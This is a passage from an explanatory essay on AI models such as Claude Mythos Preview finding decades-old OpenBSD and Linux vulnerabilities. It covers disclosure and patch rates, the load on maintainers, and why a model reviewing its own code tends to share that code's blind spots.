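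A reviewer can find a defect by reading the code, without waiting for its trigger or recreating it. In 2026, AI models found faults this way that people had missed for decades. Anthropic reports that many of the bugs found by its model Claude Mythos Preview were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Two network packets could crash any server running OpenBSD, and VentureBeat reports that expert audits and fuzzing had both missed the bug. The search cost about $20,000. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the better guide to the price.

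Other models and tools have also found old faults in Linux. Red Hat describes a 23-year-old fault that an Anthropic researcher found with Claude Code. Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* credits a security company's AI tool, VEGA, with finding GhostLock. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* describes a fault from 2017 that a researcher found with another company's tool.

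In October 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model found a flaw that could let an attacker remotely take over some Linux servers. According to CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026), the flaw had been in Linux since January 2016. IT-Administrator's *KI baut Zero-Click-Exploit für den Linux-Kernel* explains that it is another race condition, and that when an attacker loses the race, the connection fails but the server keeps running. A canary check would be very unlikely to notice an occasional failed connection.

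Reading code can uncover defects in parts that tests seldom run, as one of Mythos Preview's finds shows. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026) describes a file-sharing program in Linux that lets a client propose a message size. The program was supposed to choose the smaller of that size and its own limit of 1,364 bytes, but it compared them as signed numbers, so a proposal of 2,147,483,648 became −2,147,483,648 and counted as the smaller. The program then accepted messages far too large for its memory buffers. About half of all 32-bit values are negative when read as signed numbers, so a fuzzer aimed at this field would probably have found the fault quickly, but it would have needed a server with an uncommon network feature switched on. Anthropic reported the fault two days after the model found it, and the correction entered the Linux code a week later.

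Most reports do not lead to a patch so quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, it reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. Finding a defect makes users' machines safer only once someone has patched it and users have installed the patch.

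Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the low number of patches in June and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The share of faults with a known patch has doubled since then, but about seven in eight still have none. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched faults, because attackers could use them, but outsiders can't easily check its totals without them.

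The people who maintain open-source software have to check these reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, said in PC Gamer's *Major Linux kernel dev says we 'can't ignore' AI* that a simple prompt gave him 60 problems with proposed fixes. About a third of the fixes were wrong, but even those pointed to a real problem. The Linux security list received two or three reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Most were sound, but many were duplicates.

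People still find old faults too. iTnews and Cybernews' *Hackers can crash millions of Nginx, Apache, SSH servers* both credit the researcher Hyunwoo Kim with finding NoisyTCP, which had been in Linux since October 2015. Neither report mentions AI in the discovery. Kim may still have used it, but NoisyTCP shouldn't count as evidence of what AI can find. The same applies to a nearly 21-year-old fault in Linux's firewall code. TechRadar's *Experts warn hackers can crack Linux firewalls using a 21-year-old security flaw* credits a French government researcher with finding it.

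Nearly all the faults in these reports are security flaws. Models can probably also find leap-day mistakes and slow leaks, but the published successes are poor evidence of how often they do.

### When the same model writes and reviews the code

The old faults that AI has found were in code that people wrote, mostly before coding agents existed. They show that a model can find what human programmers and reviewers missed, but not that it would find its own mistakes. A model that overlooks 29 February when it writes a date calculation may also overlook it when it reviews one.

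AI reviewers miss some defects. Notebookcheck describes Bad Epoll, a Linux fault that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. Mythos had reviewed the same code section and found a related flaw, but missed this one, which a person later found. Lee Jia Jie of the security firm STAR Labs found another Linux fault, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), he writes that AI helped him work quickly but had "clear blind spots", so he still had to rely on his own judgement.

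Such cases don't show how often a model misses a fault, or whether it misses faults more often in its own code than in other people's. The measured evidence is indirect, because it comes from experiments on how models write programs and answer questions, not on how they review code. Ron and colleagues found that different coding agents made the same geometry mistake, and other researchers found that models often choose the same wrong answer on tests. The duplicate reports to Linux suggest that people who use the same AI tools find the same faults, and so probably miss some of the same ones. But easy faults would produce duplicate reports even if each tool missed different faults.

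Repeated reviews by the same model miss the faults that lie in its blind spots. As an invented example, suppose a model's code contains 950 slips and 50 misconceptions, and each review by a fresh copy of the model finds 90% of the remaining slips but none of the misconceptions. One review leaves 145 faults, two leave about 60, and three leave about 51. Further reviews by the same model would find almost nothing more. If a person or a different model does the second review instead, and finds half of the misconceptions as well as 90% of the remaining slips, only about 35 faults remain.

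A model can probably find some of its own misconceptions. One that overlooks leap years while writing a certificate program may recognise the problem when asked what the program does on 29 February. Reviewers can therefore find more defects with the same model by giving it a list of triggers to check. A good time to do this is when a developer proposes a change, which is when Anthropic advises scanning it.

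Tests that run the code depend less on which cases the model identifies. Hypothesis generates its own dates, so with enough examples it will try 29 February even if neither the writer nor the reviewer considered leap years. But an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misconception into both. If it treats dropping the extra digits as correct rounding, its tests will check for the truncated values, and a program like the one that calculated the Vancouver index would pass.
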